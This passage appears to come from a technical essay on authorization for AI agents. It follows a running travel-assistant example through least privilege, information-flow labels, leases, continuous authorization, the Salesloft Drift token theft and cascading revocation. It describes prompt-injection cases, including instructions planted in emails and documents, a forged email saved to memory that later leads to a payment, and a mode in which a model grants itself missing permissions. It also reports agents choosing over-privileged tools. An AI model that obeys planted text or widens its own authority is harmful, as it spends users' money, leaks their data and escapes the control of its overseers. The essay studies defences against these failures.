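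Zhou and Zhang emphasise a further limit. If the assistant proposes to use the outside comparison service, a perfect optimiser will find the smallest set of permissions for doing so, but it will not change the plan to compare the hotels locally. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) would instead have the agent take privilege into account while it plans. The plan may also change after the agent has read the first few results, in which case the calculation has to start again.

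MiniScope's permissions also cannot be more precise than the scopes that providers offer. *PAuth* proposes authorising specific operations instead. OAuth typically gives a program permission to make transfers in general, but under PAuth a request to send Bob 100 dollars would authorise only that transfer. The bank would receive a symbolic description of the call to expect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that translating a request into such a description can be ambiguous. For example, "Send Bob what I owe him" does not state the amount, which has to come from another source.

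### What a call does inside an application

A rule about a tool call is useful only if it reflects what the call does. A call named `get_events` may return one day of Ana's calendar or ten years of it. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application describes its resources as a tree, such as year, month and day, and provides a function that maps each call and its arguments to the permissions that call needs.

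Suppose Ana has let the assistant read her calendar for November, and it asks for all events from 10 November to 5 December. AC4A intercepts the call and proceeds as follows.

1. The calendar's function reports the need: permission to read 10–30 November and 1–5 December.
2. AC4A subtracts what Ana has granted, using a second function from the calendar application. This leaves 1–5 December.
3. Because something is left over, AC4A refuses the call. Ana's dashboard displays the missing permission.

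The same permissions apply when an agent uses a web browser. Before the agent receives a page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent may not see or click. Sharma and Grossman treat the agent as untrusted, so its reasons for making a call do not matter.

AC4A relies on applications to report correctly what each call accesses. If a calendar's function reports that a call reads only January when it also reads half of February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit and cannot independently detect the error. On web pages, any element that matches no rule stays visible. This is convenient for headings and logos, but if a site changed its layout and the rules no longer matched the calendar, the agent could see every appointment.

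Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking with Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. In the game, the agent could not list earlier games until it had permission to read them, and even then it could not delete one. The case studies show that the mechanism works on real interfaces, but they are too few to estimate how often it would block legitimate work.

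### Why checks on calls miss the flow of data

The assistant properly held the rights it used to give Ana's passport scan to the stranger who asked for it. Rules on tool calls leave the same gap. If the assistant may read Ana's travel folder and write to the hotel, it could give the hotel her passport number on request without breaking either rule, even though the two permissions together do not authorize it to share what is in the folder.

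A stricter rule about the mail tool would help only a little. If the rule forbade attachments, the assistant could type the number into the message, and if it also searched messages for the number, the assistant could write the number out in words. Whether a message is acceptable depends on where its contents came from, and the call to the mail tool does not include that information.

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as a program uses it. One label can record who may read a value and another whether it comes from a trusted source. When a program combines values a and b into a new value c, a simple pair of rules is:

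readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

c is trusted only if both a and b are trusted

If only Ana and the airline may read the passport scan, then only they may read any message based on it, however the assistant words the message. The mail tool can then block such a message from being sent to the hotel.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps track of such dependencies by separating the planning of a task from the processing of its data. If Ana asks the assistant to tell the hotel when she lands, the planning model sees her request but none of her mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

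```
message = find_mail("flight confirmation")
arrival = extract(message, "arrival time")
send_mail(to=hotel_address, body=arrival)
```

An interpreter runs the program, records that `arrival` came from `message`, and checks the policy before sending the mail. An instruction planted in the flight confirmation cannot add a line to the program, but it could still make the extracted arrival time wrong, so the hotel might expect Ana at midnight.

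FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in the same year, carries labels for confidentiality and integrity through the agent's usual cycle of calling tools and reading results. Zhou and Zhang explain that it relies on trusted code around each tool to label the results correctly. If that code marked a stranger's email as trusted, later checks would accept the email.

Labels also make some legitimate tasks harder. The assistant, for example, has to choose a hotel using hotel websites, none of which are trusted. If untrusted data could never influence a payment, the assistant could not book any hotel. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to an agent's internal architecture and affects its success rate on legitimate tasks. They also note that FIDES needs someone to label the data sources in advance.

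Practical systems therefore need exceptions. "Endorsement" lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, such as the choice among twelve hotels that already meet Ana's conditions. "Declassification" lets the system release restricted data, for example by sending the passport number to the airline. Each exception has to be narrow, because an attacker who can trigger one can get around the labels. Another system, Prudentia, lets the planner see the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan that needs fewer exceptions.

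### The authorization-execution gap

In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat these failures as cases of an "authorization-execution gap", the difference between what a person means to authorise and what the agent finally does. They trace the gap to incomplete instructions, outside content that the agent treats as instructions, and limits that are lost as work passes between agents.

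In their example, Alice asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston "tomorrow morning for under $250". Her instruction leaves open whether the limit includes fees and what the agent should do if no such flight exists. A banner on the booking site recommends business class for $40 more, and an agent that ranks the flights could mistake this for Alice's preference. Even without that mistake, three agents can together exceed her budget. The first picks a morning flight, the second picks an economy ticket at $235, and the third adds $28 in taxes and seat fees without checking the budget. Alice pays $263, although each step looked acceptable to the agent that performed it.

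Wu and colleagues argue that the same visible failure can require different remedies. If an agent discloses private data because its instructions were vague, better detection of planted text will not help. They also argue that a check at the start cannot be enough, because the banner and the fees appear only later. They propose checks during the work, including before an action takes effect, before the agent stores something in memory, and when it hands work to another agent.

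This position paper contains no experiment of its own. Wu and colleagues consider the objection that restricted workflows and human approval already address the problem. They accept that these can reduce the risk substantially, but reply that an agent can satisfy the early limits and still depart from them later. Alice's fees support this reply, because approving the 235-dollar ticket would not have prevented the final charge, but checking the total at the moment of payment would have.

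A more serious difficulty is that a program cannot observe what Alice intended. The proposed check compares each action with the scope the agent inferred from her instructions. If the agent wrongly inferred that 250 dollars meant the fare before fees, the 263-dollar charge would pass. Wu and colleagues also propose an earlier check for missing conditions, and they want agents to pause or ask when in doubt. These measures can reveal questions the agent recognises as open, but not a misreading it is confident about.

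A permission can also be too wide before anything goes wrong. If the flight agent can delete Ana's mail, this is worth fixing even if the agent never does it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) distinguishes the authorization-execution gap, which appears while an agent runs, from a lasting mismatch between an agent's mandate and its authority. It proposes that security teams record such mismatches as vulnerabilities, each with an owner and a closure date.

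### Information that informs and information that authorises

An agent needs outside content such as hotel prices, addresses and flight times, so it cannot ignore all of it. Zhou and Zhang's distinction between evidence and authority offers a way to use such content safely. In their example, a user lets an agent send a report to a contact at a partner company. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which settles a choice the user has already permitted. The agent then reads a document that contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Copying him in would add a recipient, so it requires consent from someone with the authority to give it.

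The test is whether information selects among actions that the grant already allows or adds new ones. Ana can also decide in advance that a source may add actions. For example, she could let the assistant follow her manager's task list, but only to change calendar entries and draft replies. This would solve part of Conseca's problem with the manager's email, because Conseca could write these limits into the policy without access to the tasks.

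Restricting the form of an answer does not stop the wrong source from influencing a decision. A system might let an outside source reply only "yes" or "no" so that the source cannot slip in instructions. But if the question is whether a confidential draft may leave the company, a "yes" from the wrong source is enough to release it. Summaries cause a related problem. "The organisers confirmed the dates and the hotel is approved" combines a fact with an approval, and a later agent cannot tell who approved the hotel or up to what price. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each such claim to its original source and recording which decisions that source may influence.

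A correct limit can also disappear between systems. If Ana allows one summary to go to Alice, but the mail service receives a token that merely permits sending mail, the service will accept a message to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that a system should meet:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy Ana approved, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives everything those controls let the agent do. The function α describes these effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows. The controls let the agent send the message to Bob, but the policy does not allow it, so the system fails the test even though the token is genuine.

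To check this, a system needs a description of what each tool can do. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make elsewhere. A check will miss any effect the contract leaves out, and it may block useful work if the contract lists effects the tool cannot have. A tool can start sending data to another company without any change to its name or arguments, so someone has to keep its contract up to date.

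### Can a language model judge intent well enough?

This machinery might be unnecessary if a capable model could understand what Ana wants and refuse everything else, and some evidence supports this view. A language model that had read only the user's request wrote the policies that cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Agents based on better-protected models also resisted most attacks without Progent. The attack success rate was 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 39.9% for GPT-4o. Progent lowered the first two rates to 0.5% and 0.3%.

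But low rates can still matter over six weeks. If the assistant read 100 planted messages and each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attacks are not independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it. Shi and colleagues tested three special detectors and found that they often missed planted instructions on AgentDojo and raised many false alarms.

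FORTIS found that models also choose too much authority when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have been enough. Such tests may leave out the hardest judgements. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, the creators of the benchmark ToolPrivBench discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

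Better models will probably improve on these results, but no model can infer a preference that Ana has not yet formed. She may not know whether she would pay 40 euros more for a quieter room until the assistant asks. Systems that predict a user's choices or automatically review actions can reduce the number of questions, but their mistakes need a limit that does not depend on the systems' own judgement.

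It therefore makes sense to let a model propose permissions and have ordinary code enforce them. This division can easily be lost, as it is in one mode of Sharma and Grossman's prototype, where a language model works out which permission is missing, grants it and lets the agent try again. They call this mode "YOLO" and write that it provides no security beyond a log of what the agent added.

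## Standing grants, expiry and repeated checks

Even a limit that ordinary code enforces without error can go out of date. Ana's grant is a standing grant, meaning it stays valid between tasks and while she is away. During its six weeks, her wishes, the things she wants to book, her employer's policy and the assistant itself can all change while her token stays the same.

| Week | What changes | Why the original grant no longer fits |
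|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ana decides to stay with a friend | the hotel agent can still book a room |
| 3 | The hotel stops offering free cancellation | Ana can no longer undo a booking without paying for it |
| 4 | Her employer starts requiring the train for short trips | the flight agent can still buy a ticket |
| 5 | The assistant's maker replaces its language model | nobody has tried the new model on Ana's mail |

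Approval of a single action can also go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may keep its permission to call an operation after the decision behind a particular call has become invalid. The paper describes a controller that compares the approval record with the current facts immediately before dispatch. Some databases use a related method, optimistic concurrency control, in which a transaction records the data it has read and, before saving its changes, checks that nobody has altered that data.

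Suppose Ana approves a hotel on Monday at 420 euros with free cancellation, and the hotel agent sends the booking on Wednesday. The controller would check the price, terms and dates again, and ask Ana if any of them had changed. The facts behind a database transaction typically have to hold for a fraction of a second, while Ana's have to hold for two days and come from several companies. Someone also has to choose which facts to record, because if the record contained only the price, the booking would go through even if the cancellation terms had changed.

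### Agents that change after approval

Ana may have tried the assistant for a few days before she trusted it with her card. By the fifth week, it may behave quite differently under the same name and credentials. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists many possible causes, including a new model, prompt, tool, configuration, memory or learned skill.

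Replacing the model could make the assistant much easier for other people to manipulate, even if its permissions stay the same. In Shi and colleagues' tests of unprotected agents, planted instructions succeeded about eight times as often with one model as with another.

A prompt contains the maker's standing instructions to the model, so a new line in it could make the assistant favour hotels that pay a commission. A tool definition describes what a tool does and what information the model should supply. The company behind a hotel search tool could add a field for the traveller's passport number to its definition, and the assistant might start filling it in.

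Memory can change how the assistant behaves without any update. In week one, the assistant might read a forged email claiming that all conference bookings go through a certain agency, and save this as a note. In week five it reads the note and pays the agency, though Ana may have deleted the email long before then.

Some agents are designed to change themselves. Shajari cites research systems such as Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. Shajari argues that if such a change affects what the agent should be allowed to do, nobody should assume the agent keeps its earlier authority just because its identity is the same.

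*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) separates an agent's composition from its identity. The paper covers whether an agent exists, what it is, whether it may act, what happened, and what it is made of. The system it describes runs checks for the first four, but the composition check has not yet been integrated.

A simple check on composition would store a fingerprint of the prompt, the tool definitions and the model's version number when Ana approves them, and compare it at intervals with a new fingerprint. This works for text that the checking service can read, but less well if the model runs at another company, which might change the model without changing the version number. Memory is harder still to check because it changes with almost every task, and if Ana had to approve every new note, she would soon stop reading them. When a fingerprint does show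 a change, someone still has to work out whether the change matters.

### Decisions before and during use

In models based on Lampson's access matrix, a right exists whether or not anyone is using it, and it permits repeated access until someone withdraws it. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu (2004) proposed a broader model, usage control, in which the system determines whether a right exists when someone tries to use it and can keep checking during use.

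The decision can depend on three kinds of factors. Authorizations compare the attributes of the requester and the resource with a set of rules. Obligations are things the requester has to do. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or the security status of the system. Each can apply before or during use:

| Factor | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | the payment fits within what is left of the 900 euros | Ana's grant is still in force while the assistant is connected to her mailbox |
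| Obligation | the assistant has sent Ana the full price, with taxes | the assistant keeps its activity log switched on |
| Condition | the bank has no security alert | the connection closes if an alert begins |

Checks during use matter most when access lasts a long time. To learn about new mail promptly, the assistant may keep a connection to Ana's mailbox open for days. A mail server that checks her grant only when the connection opens falls short of complete mediation. Park and Sandhu mention continued checks for revocation as an example of an ongoing authorization, and noted in 2004 that systems rarely had them.

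The model also allows attributes to change with use. The remainder of Ana's 900 euros is one such attribute, and a shared counter tracks it. After a flight for 430 euros, 470 remain, so the card service will refuse a hotel for 480, even though that is below the original limit.

The right time for the update depends on whether the user pays in advance. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, Alice pays a music library a dollar an hour, and the library can add up her time after each track. If she has paid in advance, the library has to deduct credit while the music plays, or she could listen for longer than she paid for. Park and Sandhu combine the three factors, the two timings and four options for updates (never, before, during or after use), and keep 16 of the 24 combinations as likely to be useful. For instance, they leave out updates during use when the system decides only before use, because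 such updates could affect only later requests.

For a hotel paid in one sum, the card service can place a hold before the money leaves. A hire car at 10 euros an hour is harder. If Ana has 50 euros left, a single check at the start would approve the car, and after eight hours she would owe 80. A check during use would reveal the problem at the fifth hour, but ending the hire while Ana is driving to the airport would be a poor remedy. Placing a hold for the highest likely charge before she gets the keys makes more sense.

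Usage control needs a trusted and timely source for every attribute, and Park and Sandhu leave the details to implementers. A bank can supply the remaining budget, but only Ana can say that she no longer wants the hotel. Until she does, every check will use the old value.

### Leases and the length of exposure

Ongoing checks work only while the service that enforces a grant can receive updates about it. A lease is a grant that expires after a fixed time unless someone renews it, so it can end even when those updates never arrive. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed this method for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server.

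In their example, a workstation fetches a program file and receives a ten-second lease. During the lease, the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server. After the lease expires, it has to check again. If someone wants to install a new version and the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change.

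For Ana, the change she wants to make to her grant corresponds to the new version of the file, and the assistant's token corresponds to the local copy. If the services that accept the token don't learn of her change, she has to wait for the token to expire. In the worst case, the old grant can continue to have effects for

exposure = *L* + ε + *W*

where *L* is the length of the lease, ε is the largest clock error and *W* is the longest time that a service may take to finish work it has already accepted. The worst case occurs when Ana makes her change just after a renewal. Suppose that the hotel's clock can be two minutes slow and that its booking queue takes up to 30 minutes. The figures for her 42 days, with the first issue counted as a renewal, are:

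| Lease | Longest exposure | Renewals in 42 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 92 minutes | 1,008 |
| 5 minutes | 37 minutes | 12,096 |
| 1 minute | 33 minutes | 60,480 |

Shortening the expiry time from 60 minutes to 5 removes more than half of the exposure but requires twelve times as many renewals. Shortening it further to 1 minute multiplies renewals by another five and removes only four more minutes of exposure, because most of the remaining exposure comes from the queue.

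Gray and Cheriton found a similar pattern in server traffic. Without a lease, a workstation had to check its copy of a file at every use. For files that only one machine was using, a ten-second lease cut this checking traffic to a tenth, and the server's total traffic was then 4.5% higher than with a lease that never ended. These figures come from 1980s workstations and can't tell us how long a lease on a mailbox should last, but they show that a fairly short lease can avoid most of the traffic from constant checks.

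Clock error also has different effects in the two settings. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the workstation subtracts an allowance for message delays and clock error, so it stops using its copy a little early. The service that receives an access token usually checks the expiry time against its own clock, so it accepts the token for longer if that clock is slow or if it adds a tolerance for clock differences.

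The exposure formula assumes that whoever renews the lease knows about the change. In ordinary OAuth, the assistant can use a refresh token to renew its access while Ana is absent. If the server checks only that the token is valid, 1,008 one-hour leases amount to a single 42-day grant. Each renewal should therefore include a check that could fail, such as whether the trip is still in Ana's calendar or whether her employer still approves it. If Ana takes three days to tell anyone that she is staying with a friend, those three days are added to the 92 minutes.

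### When the renewing service is down

A lease also makes the assistant depend on the service that renews it. Suppose this service fails for ten minutes. If the assistant always waits until the last moment to renew, a 60-minute lease has a one-in-six chance of running out during the failure. Trying to renew from the halfway point removes this risk, because the lease then always has at least 30 minutes left when a failure begins. A 5-minute lease will run out during the failure however early the assistant renews.

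If the lease runs out, the safe default is for the assistant to stop, even though Ana may miss a cheap fare. If services accepted an expired token until the renewing service returned, an attacker who had stolen the token could keep using it by blocking the renewing service. A reasonable compromise is for services to let the assistant read Ana's calendar for a short, fixed period after expiry but refuse payments and outgoing mail, so that she isn't charged under a grant she has already ended.

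Gray and Cheriton point out that a server restarting after a crash has to honour the leases it granted before the crash. It can keep a detailed record of them, or it can remember only the length of the longest lease and delay all changes for that long after restarting. Similarly, a renewing service that has lost its records should wait a full hour before it tells Ana that no 60-minute token remains in use.

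### Long grants that issue short ones

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, a June 2026 framework for agents that run repeatedly without a person present. (Another system has the same name.) AgentBound separates the long-lasting grant that Ana signs from the credentials that her assistant uses. If Ana's assistant worked on her trip every morning, the process would be as follows.

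1. Ana signs a standing delegation. It contains the assistant's identity, the widest scope it may ever have, how often it runs and a final end date. No outside service accepts this document as permission to act.
2. Each morning, the AgentBound engine fetches the current version of Ana's "constitution", a signed document with her rules for the assistant.
3. The engine issues a task delegation with its own identifier, a scope within the standing delegation, a short lifetime and a fingerprint of the constitution's current version.
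4. When the assistant proposes an action, the engine consults the delegation, the constitution and a contract in which the website describes what the action does and whether it is reversible. The strictest of the three verdicts applies.
5. The task delegation expires, and the assistant needs a new one for its next run.

In week three Ana could add a rule that the assistant must ask before booking anything she cannot cancel. The rule would apply from the next morning, without a new consent screen. The run already under way when she added the rule would still refer to the old version, so *L* in the exposure formula is the lifetime of a task delegation.

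Automatic updates can also loosen the rules. If Ana deletes a restriction by mistake, the assistant will have more freedom the next day. The standing delegation limits the damage, because no change to the constitution can take the assistant beyond the scope and end date she signed.

The two levels limit what an attacker can do with a stolen task delegation, which works only for part of one run. They don't protect against an attacker who takes over the engine, because the engine can issue new task delegations until the end date. Kaul and colleagues assume that the engine, signing keys and stored policies remain secure and that the agent can't bypass the engine. They also state that AgentBound doesn't directly defend against prompt injection. They have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but haven't yet published results, so its error rate and the delay it adds to each action are unknown.

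The standing delegation identifies the assistant but does not describe its components. If the assistant's model were replaced, it would presumably still receive its next task delegation, unless Ana had written a rule about new models.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

Shajari's November 2026 proposal, assurance-conditioned continuous authorization, deals directly with agents that have changed. Ana sets an upper limit on the assistant's authority. Within that limit, the assistant's authority at any given moment depends on the evidence that it can be trusted with it.

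The evidence has to be valid and apply to the present situation. Suppose the maker has tested the assistant against forged emails and then replaces the model. The test report is still genuine, but it describes the old model, so it no longer supports the claim that the assistant resists forgeries. Ana's policy might then let the assistant draft mail and suggest bookings, but not send mail or pay for bookings. If the new model passes the same tests, the assistant gets its authority back, up to the limit Ana set.

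An agent's authority can also shrink even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari describes a trading agent whose tests assume ordinary market conditions. Those tests no longer apply during a severe disruption, so the system might lower the agent's limits or require a person to approve each trade.

A number called the authority epoch prevents the system from acting on outdated authorisations. It goes up by one whenever the agent's effective authority increases or decreases. In Shajari's example, the system authorises an order in epoch 41 and queues it. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence lowers the trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The enforcement point then rejects the order, which needs a new authorisation.

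Shajari tested the system with a trading profile and a simulated broker. In the scripted scenarios, it reduced and restored authority and rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. These tests are evidence that the mechanism can work in software, but they covered only one field and conditions that its designer chose. For Ana's assistant, someone would have to test each new version, publish the results in a form her provider could use, and record which evidence depends on which model, tool or prompt. If that record was incomplete, the system could miss a change.

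*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that how long a permission lasts should depend on the stakes. For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, an agent could have standing permissions based on facts that others can verify, such as its safety certificates or reputation. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it would get access only when needed and only for the immediate task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The paper includes sending an external email among its examples of irreversible actions. By this standard, Ana should hesitate to give her assistant a six-week permission to send mail, even though sending mail seems less harmful than spending money.

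They also propose that permissions last only while an agent maintains the required level of trust. If its reputation suddenly drops or a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, an automatic "circuit breaker" would cancel its active tokens along the whole chain of delegation. The flight and hotel agents would lose their access along with the assistant.

Such signals can end a grant long before its lease runs out, but false alarms are a serious problem over six weeks. If the assistant takes 200 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will stop the assistant about eight times during Ana's project. One of those stops might come after the assistant buys a flight but before it finds a room. Reputation is also a doubtful signal. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can improve its score by accepting only easy tasks, and in Ramil and colleagues' scenario,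 the operator replaces the model after the agent has earned a good reputation.

Disuse is a simpler signal. Android withdraws sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, from apps that the user has not used for a few months. This works for an app that someone installed for one holiday and forgot, but it works less well for agents, because an assistant that checks Ana's mail every hour is never idle. A similar rule for agents would have to count the days since Ana last dealt with the assistant and ignore the assistant's own activity. The period would also have to be much shorter than Android's, since her whole project lasts only six weeks. For example, after ten days without contact from her, the assistant might keep watching fares but lose the right to buy.

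### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to take data from companies that had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to their customer databases at Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of what happened:

| Date | Event |
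|---|---|
| 8 August | earliest known use of the stolen OAuth tokens against Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | the attackers use tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | latest known use against Salesforce customers |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active access and refresh tokens for Drift |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens, and announces that it has revoked them |

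The tokens for Salesforce therefore still worked for twelve days after the first known misuse. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Google had its own interest in the case because it provided the mail accounts, and it stressed that nobody had broken into Workspace itself.

Short-lived access tokens alone might not have helped. The Hacker News reports that the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which may let a thief renew access just as the real application does. Expiry cuts off a thief only if renewal requires something the thief doesn't have, such as a key that never leaves the application's server.

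Checks during use might have helped more. Google's list of traces includes program names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" and many addresses belonging to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A service that compared each connection with Drift's normal traffic could have cut off some of these sessions. But the pattern is easier to recognise afterwards, and careful attackers could have imitated Drift's usual traffic more closely.

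Revoking the tokens also did not disable any other credentials in the stolen data. The attackers searched that data for secrets, including passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud platform, and Google judged that this was their main aim. Any key they found could keep working after 20 August, so Google told affected companies to look for such secrets in their own data and replace them.

### How often access outlasts the task

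Most figures on this problem come from companies that sell products to fix it. Delinea (2026), which sells access-control products, published a survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of the IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule, some leave credentials active until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools.

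The access that remains can be wide. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles* reports from the same survey that in half of cases the agent acts with the rights of the person who started it. It also reports that 55% of organisations needed a day or longer to notice that an agent had exceeded its intended scope. Expiry helps because it requires no detection. A one-hour lease that nobody renews will end long before such an organisation notices the problem.

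In the survey, 87% of the IT leaders said that an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year, but Clubic reports that only about three quarters of them had confirmed it. The survey measures what people believe about their own organisations, and Delinea benefits if they are worried.

In an earlier Delinea survey, from March, 59% of organisations said they lacked a workable alternative to standing privileged access for agents and other programs. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, found that 92% of organisations failed to replace the credentials of non-human accounts every 90 days. Even that schedule could leave Ana's assistant with the same credential for its entire six weeks. In a third survey, from October, Delinea asked senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK about AI in their main business applications.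 It reported that "a sizable share" had agents that kept running after the person who deployed them had left, but did not give the number.

Automatically removing access may still leave an agent running for a while. Help Net Security notes that some organisations can revoke a credential at once but need more time to end the session in which the agent is using it.

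## Revoking a grant and everything derived from it

Suppose Ana's department keeps a folder of travel documents, and both Ana and her manager may share it. Ana gives the assistant the right to read the folder, and the assistant passes this right on to the flight agent. Ana can later withdraw the right she gave the assistant, but the flight agent's right came from her only indirectly, so the system needs a rule for what happens to it.

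### As if the grant had never existed

Database designers faced this problem in the 1970s, when users of shared databases began to give each other access to their tables. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, proposed that revoking a grant should leave everyone's permissions as if the grant had never occurred. They designed this rule for System R, a database IBM was developing.

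The rule can have surprising results. Suppose the following happens to the travel folder:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ana (A) lets the assistant (B) read the folder and pass the right on |
| 20 | The assistant lets the flight agent (C) read the folder |
| 30 | Ana's manager (D) also lets the assistant read the folder and pass the right on |
| 40 | Ana revokes her grant |

Without Ana's grant, the assistant would have had no right to pass on at time 20, so its grant to the flight agent would have failed. The manager's grant at time 30 would still have succeeded. So when Ana revokes her grant, the assistant keeps its right and the flight agent loses its own.

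The database doesn't have to replay the whole history to work this out. It stores the time of each grant and proceeds as follows.

1. It deletes Ana's grant to the assistant.
2. It looks for the assistant's earliest remaining grant that includes the right to pass access on. This is the manager's, from time 30.
3. It revokes every grant the assistant made before then, including the one to the flight agent at time 20. If the assistant had no such grant left, all its onward grants would go.
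4. It repeats the second and third steps for everyone who has just lost a grant.

If the manager's grant had come at time 15, the flight agent would have kept its right.

The timestamp rule prevents two agents from keeping a revoked right by granting it to each other. Suppose the flight agent receives a right at time 10 and passes it to the hotel agent at time 20, and the hotel agent passes it back at time 30. The assistant then revokes the original grant. The earliest grant the flight agent still holds dates from time 30, so the rule also revokes the grant it made to the hotel agent at time 20. That leaves the hotel agent without the right, so its grant to the flight agent is revoked too. Under a simpler rule that let an agent keep everything as long as somebody else had also given it the right, both agents would keep the right because each would still have a grant from the other.

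Griffiths and Wade acknowledge that people may not be able to predict the effect of revoking a grant. Ana, for example, may not know about her manager's grant, so she can't tell whether the flight agent will lose access. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label their grants. If Ana labels hers "conference trip" and the assistant uses the same label when it passes the right on, her revocation removes the flight agent's right even if the assistant had an earlier grant from the manager. This works only if the assistant attaches the label, so a platform for agents would do better to attach it automatically.

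Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, found that the original method sometimes denied users rights they should have had. System R kept only the earlier of two identical grants between the same users. Suppose the assistant grants the flight agent access a second time, at time 35. System R ignores this as a duplicate. When Ana revokes her grant at time 40, System R deletes the assistant's grant from time 20, and the flight agent loses access. The flight agent should have kept it, because the manager's grant at 30 and the assistant's at 35 would have been enough without Ana's. Fagin's version stores both of the assistant's grants, so the later one survives. He proved that this modified mechanism is correct.

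### Different kinds of revocation

People revoke rights for different reasons, and a single rule doesn't suit all of them. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, added a revocation that does not cascade to the rights a user has passed on. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, then classified revocations along three dimensions. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, summarise these as propagation (how far the revocation spreads), dominance (whether it overrides grants from other people) and resilience (whether it blocks later grants). Each dimension has two options:

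| Dimension | Choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | local: only the direct recipient loses the right | a colleague changes jobs and loses access to the folder, but the assistant he authorised keeps working |
| Propagation | global: the loss spreads to everyone further down the chain | the colleague has misused the folder, so the agents he authorised lose access too |
| Dominance | weak: grants from other people stay | Ana withdraws the flight agent's access, but her manager's separate grant to it survives |
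| Dominance | strong: the revocation also overrides grants from people whose own authority depends on the revoker | Ana withdraws the flight agent's access, and the assistant's grant to it stops working as well |
| Resilience | deletion: the right can come back through a new grant | Ana plans to stay with a friend and removes the hotel agent's right to book, which the assistant can restore if the friend cancels |
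| Resilience | negative: a block also overrides later grants until someone lifts it | the hotel agent has leaked Ana's passport number, so she blocks it from the folder |

These choices give eight combinations. For an agent whose sub-agents also serve other users, the best default is a weak, global deletion. Suppose the flight agent works for both Ana and her colleague Ben. When Ana revokes the assistant's access, the flight agent should lose the access it received through her assistant but keep what it received from Ben. A strong or negative revocation could interrupt Ben's booking, even though Ana's decision has nothing to do with him. A block makes sense if the flight agent itself is unsafe, but then the company that runs it should also stop it for everyone.

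Cramer and Casini found several problems in the 2001 definitions. A weak negative revocation, for instance, is a contradiction, because a weak revocation leaves other people's grants in place and a block is supposed to override them. Strong deletions can also cause lasting damage. Suppose Ana authorises a monitoring program to override other grants, and the program wrongly deletes the assistant's access. If she then revokes the program's power, the assistant's access doesn't return, because the deletion left no trace of the original grant. Cramer and Casini would instead deactivate the grant with a negative authorisation, so that it could become active again once the program lost its power. This approach would benefit any system that lets an automatic monitor cancel an agent's permissions.

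Blocks can cause problems when several of them interact. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues show in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that two published definitions can let a program in even though every chain from the owner to that program contains someone who has blocked it. A safer definition closes this gap but makes deciding who has access NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The problem becomes manageable if the system limits the length of delegation chains or requires all principals to form a tree. A tree gives each agent a single parent, which would rule out a flight agent shared by Ana and Ben, so the practical option for shared agents is to keep chains short.

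### Removing one link from a graph

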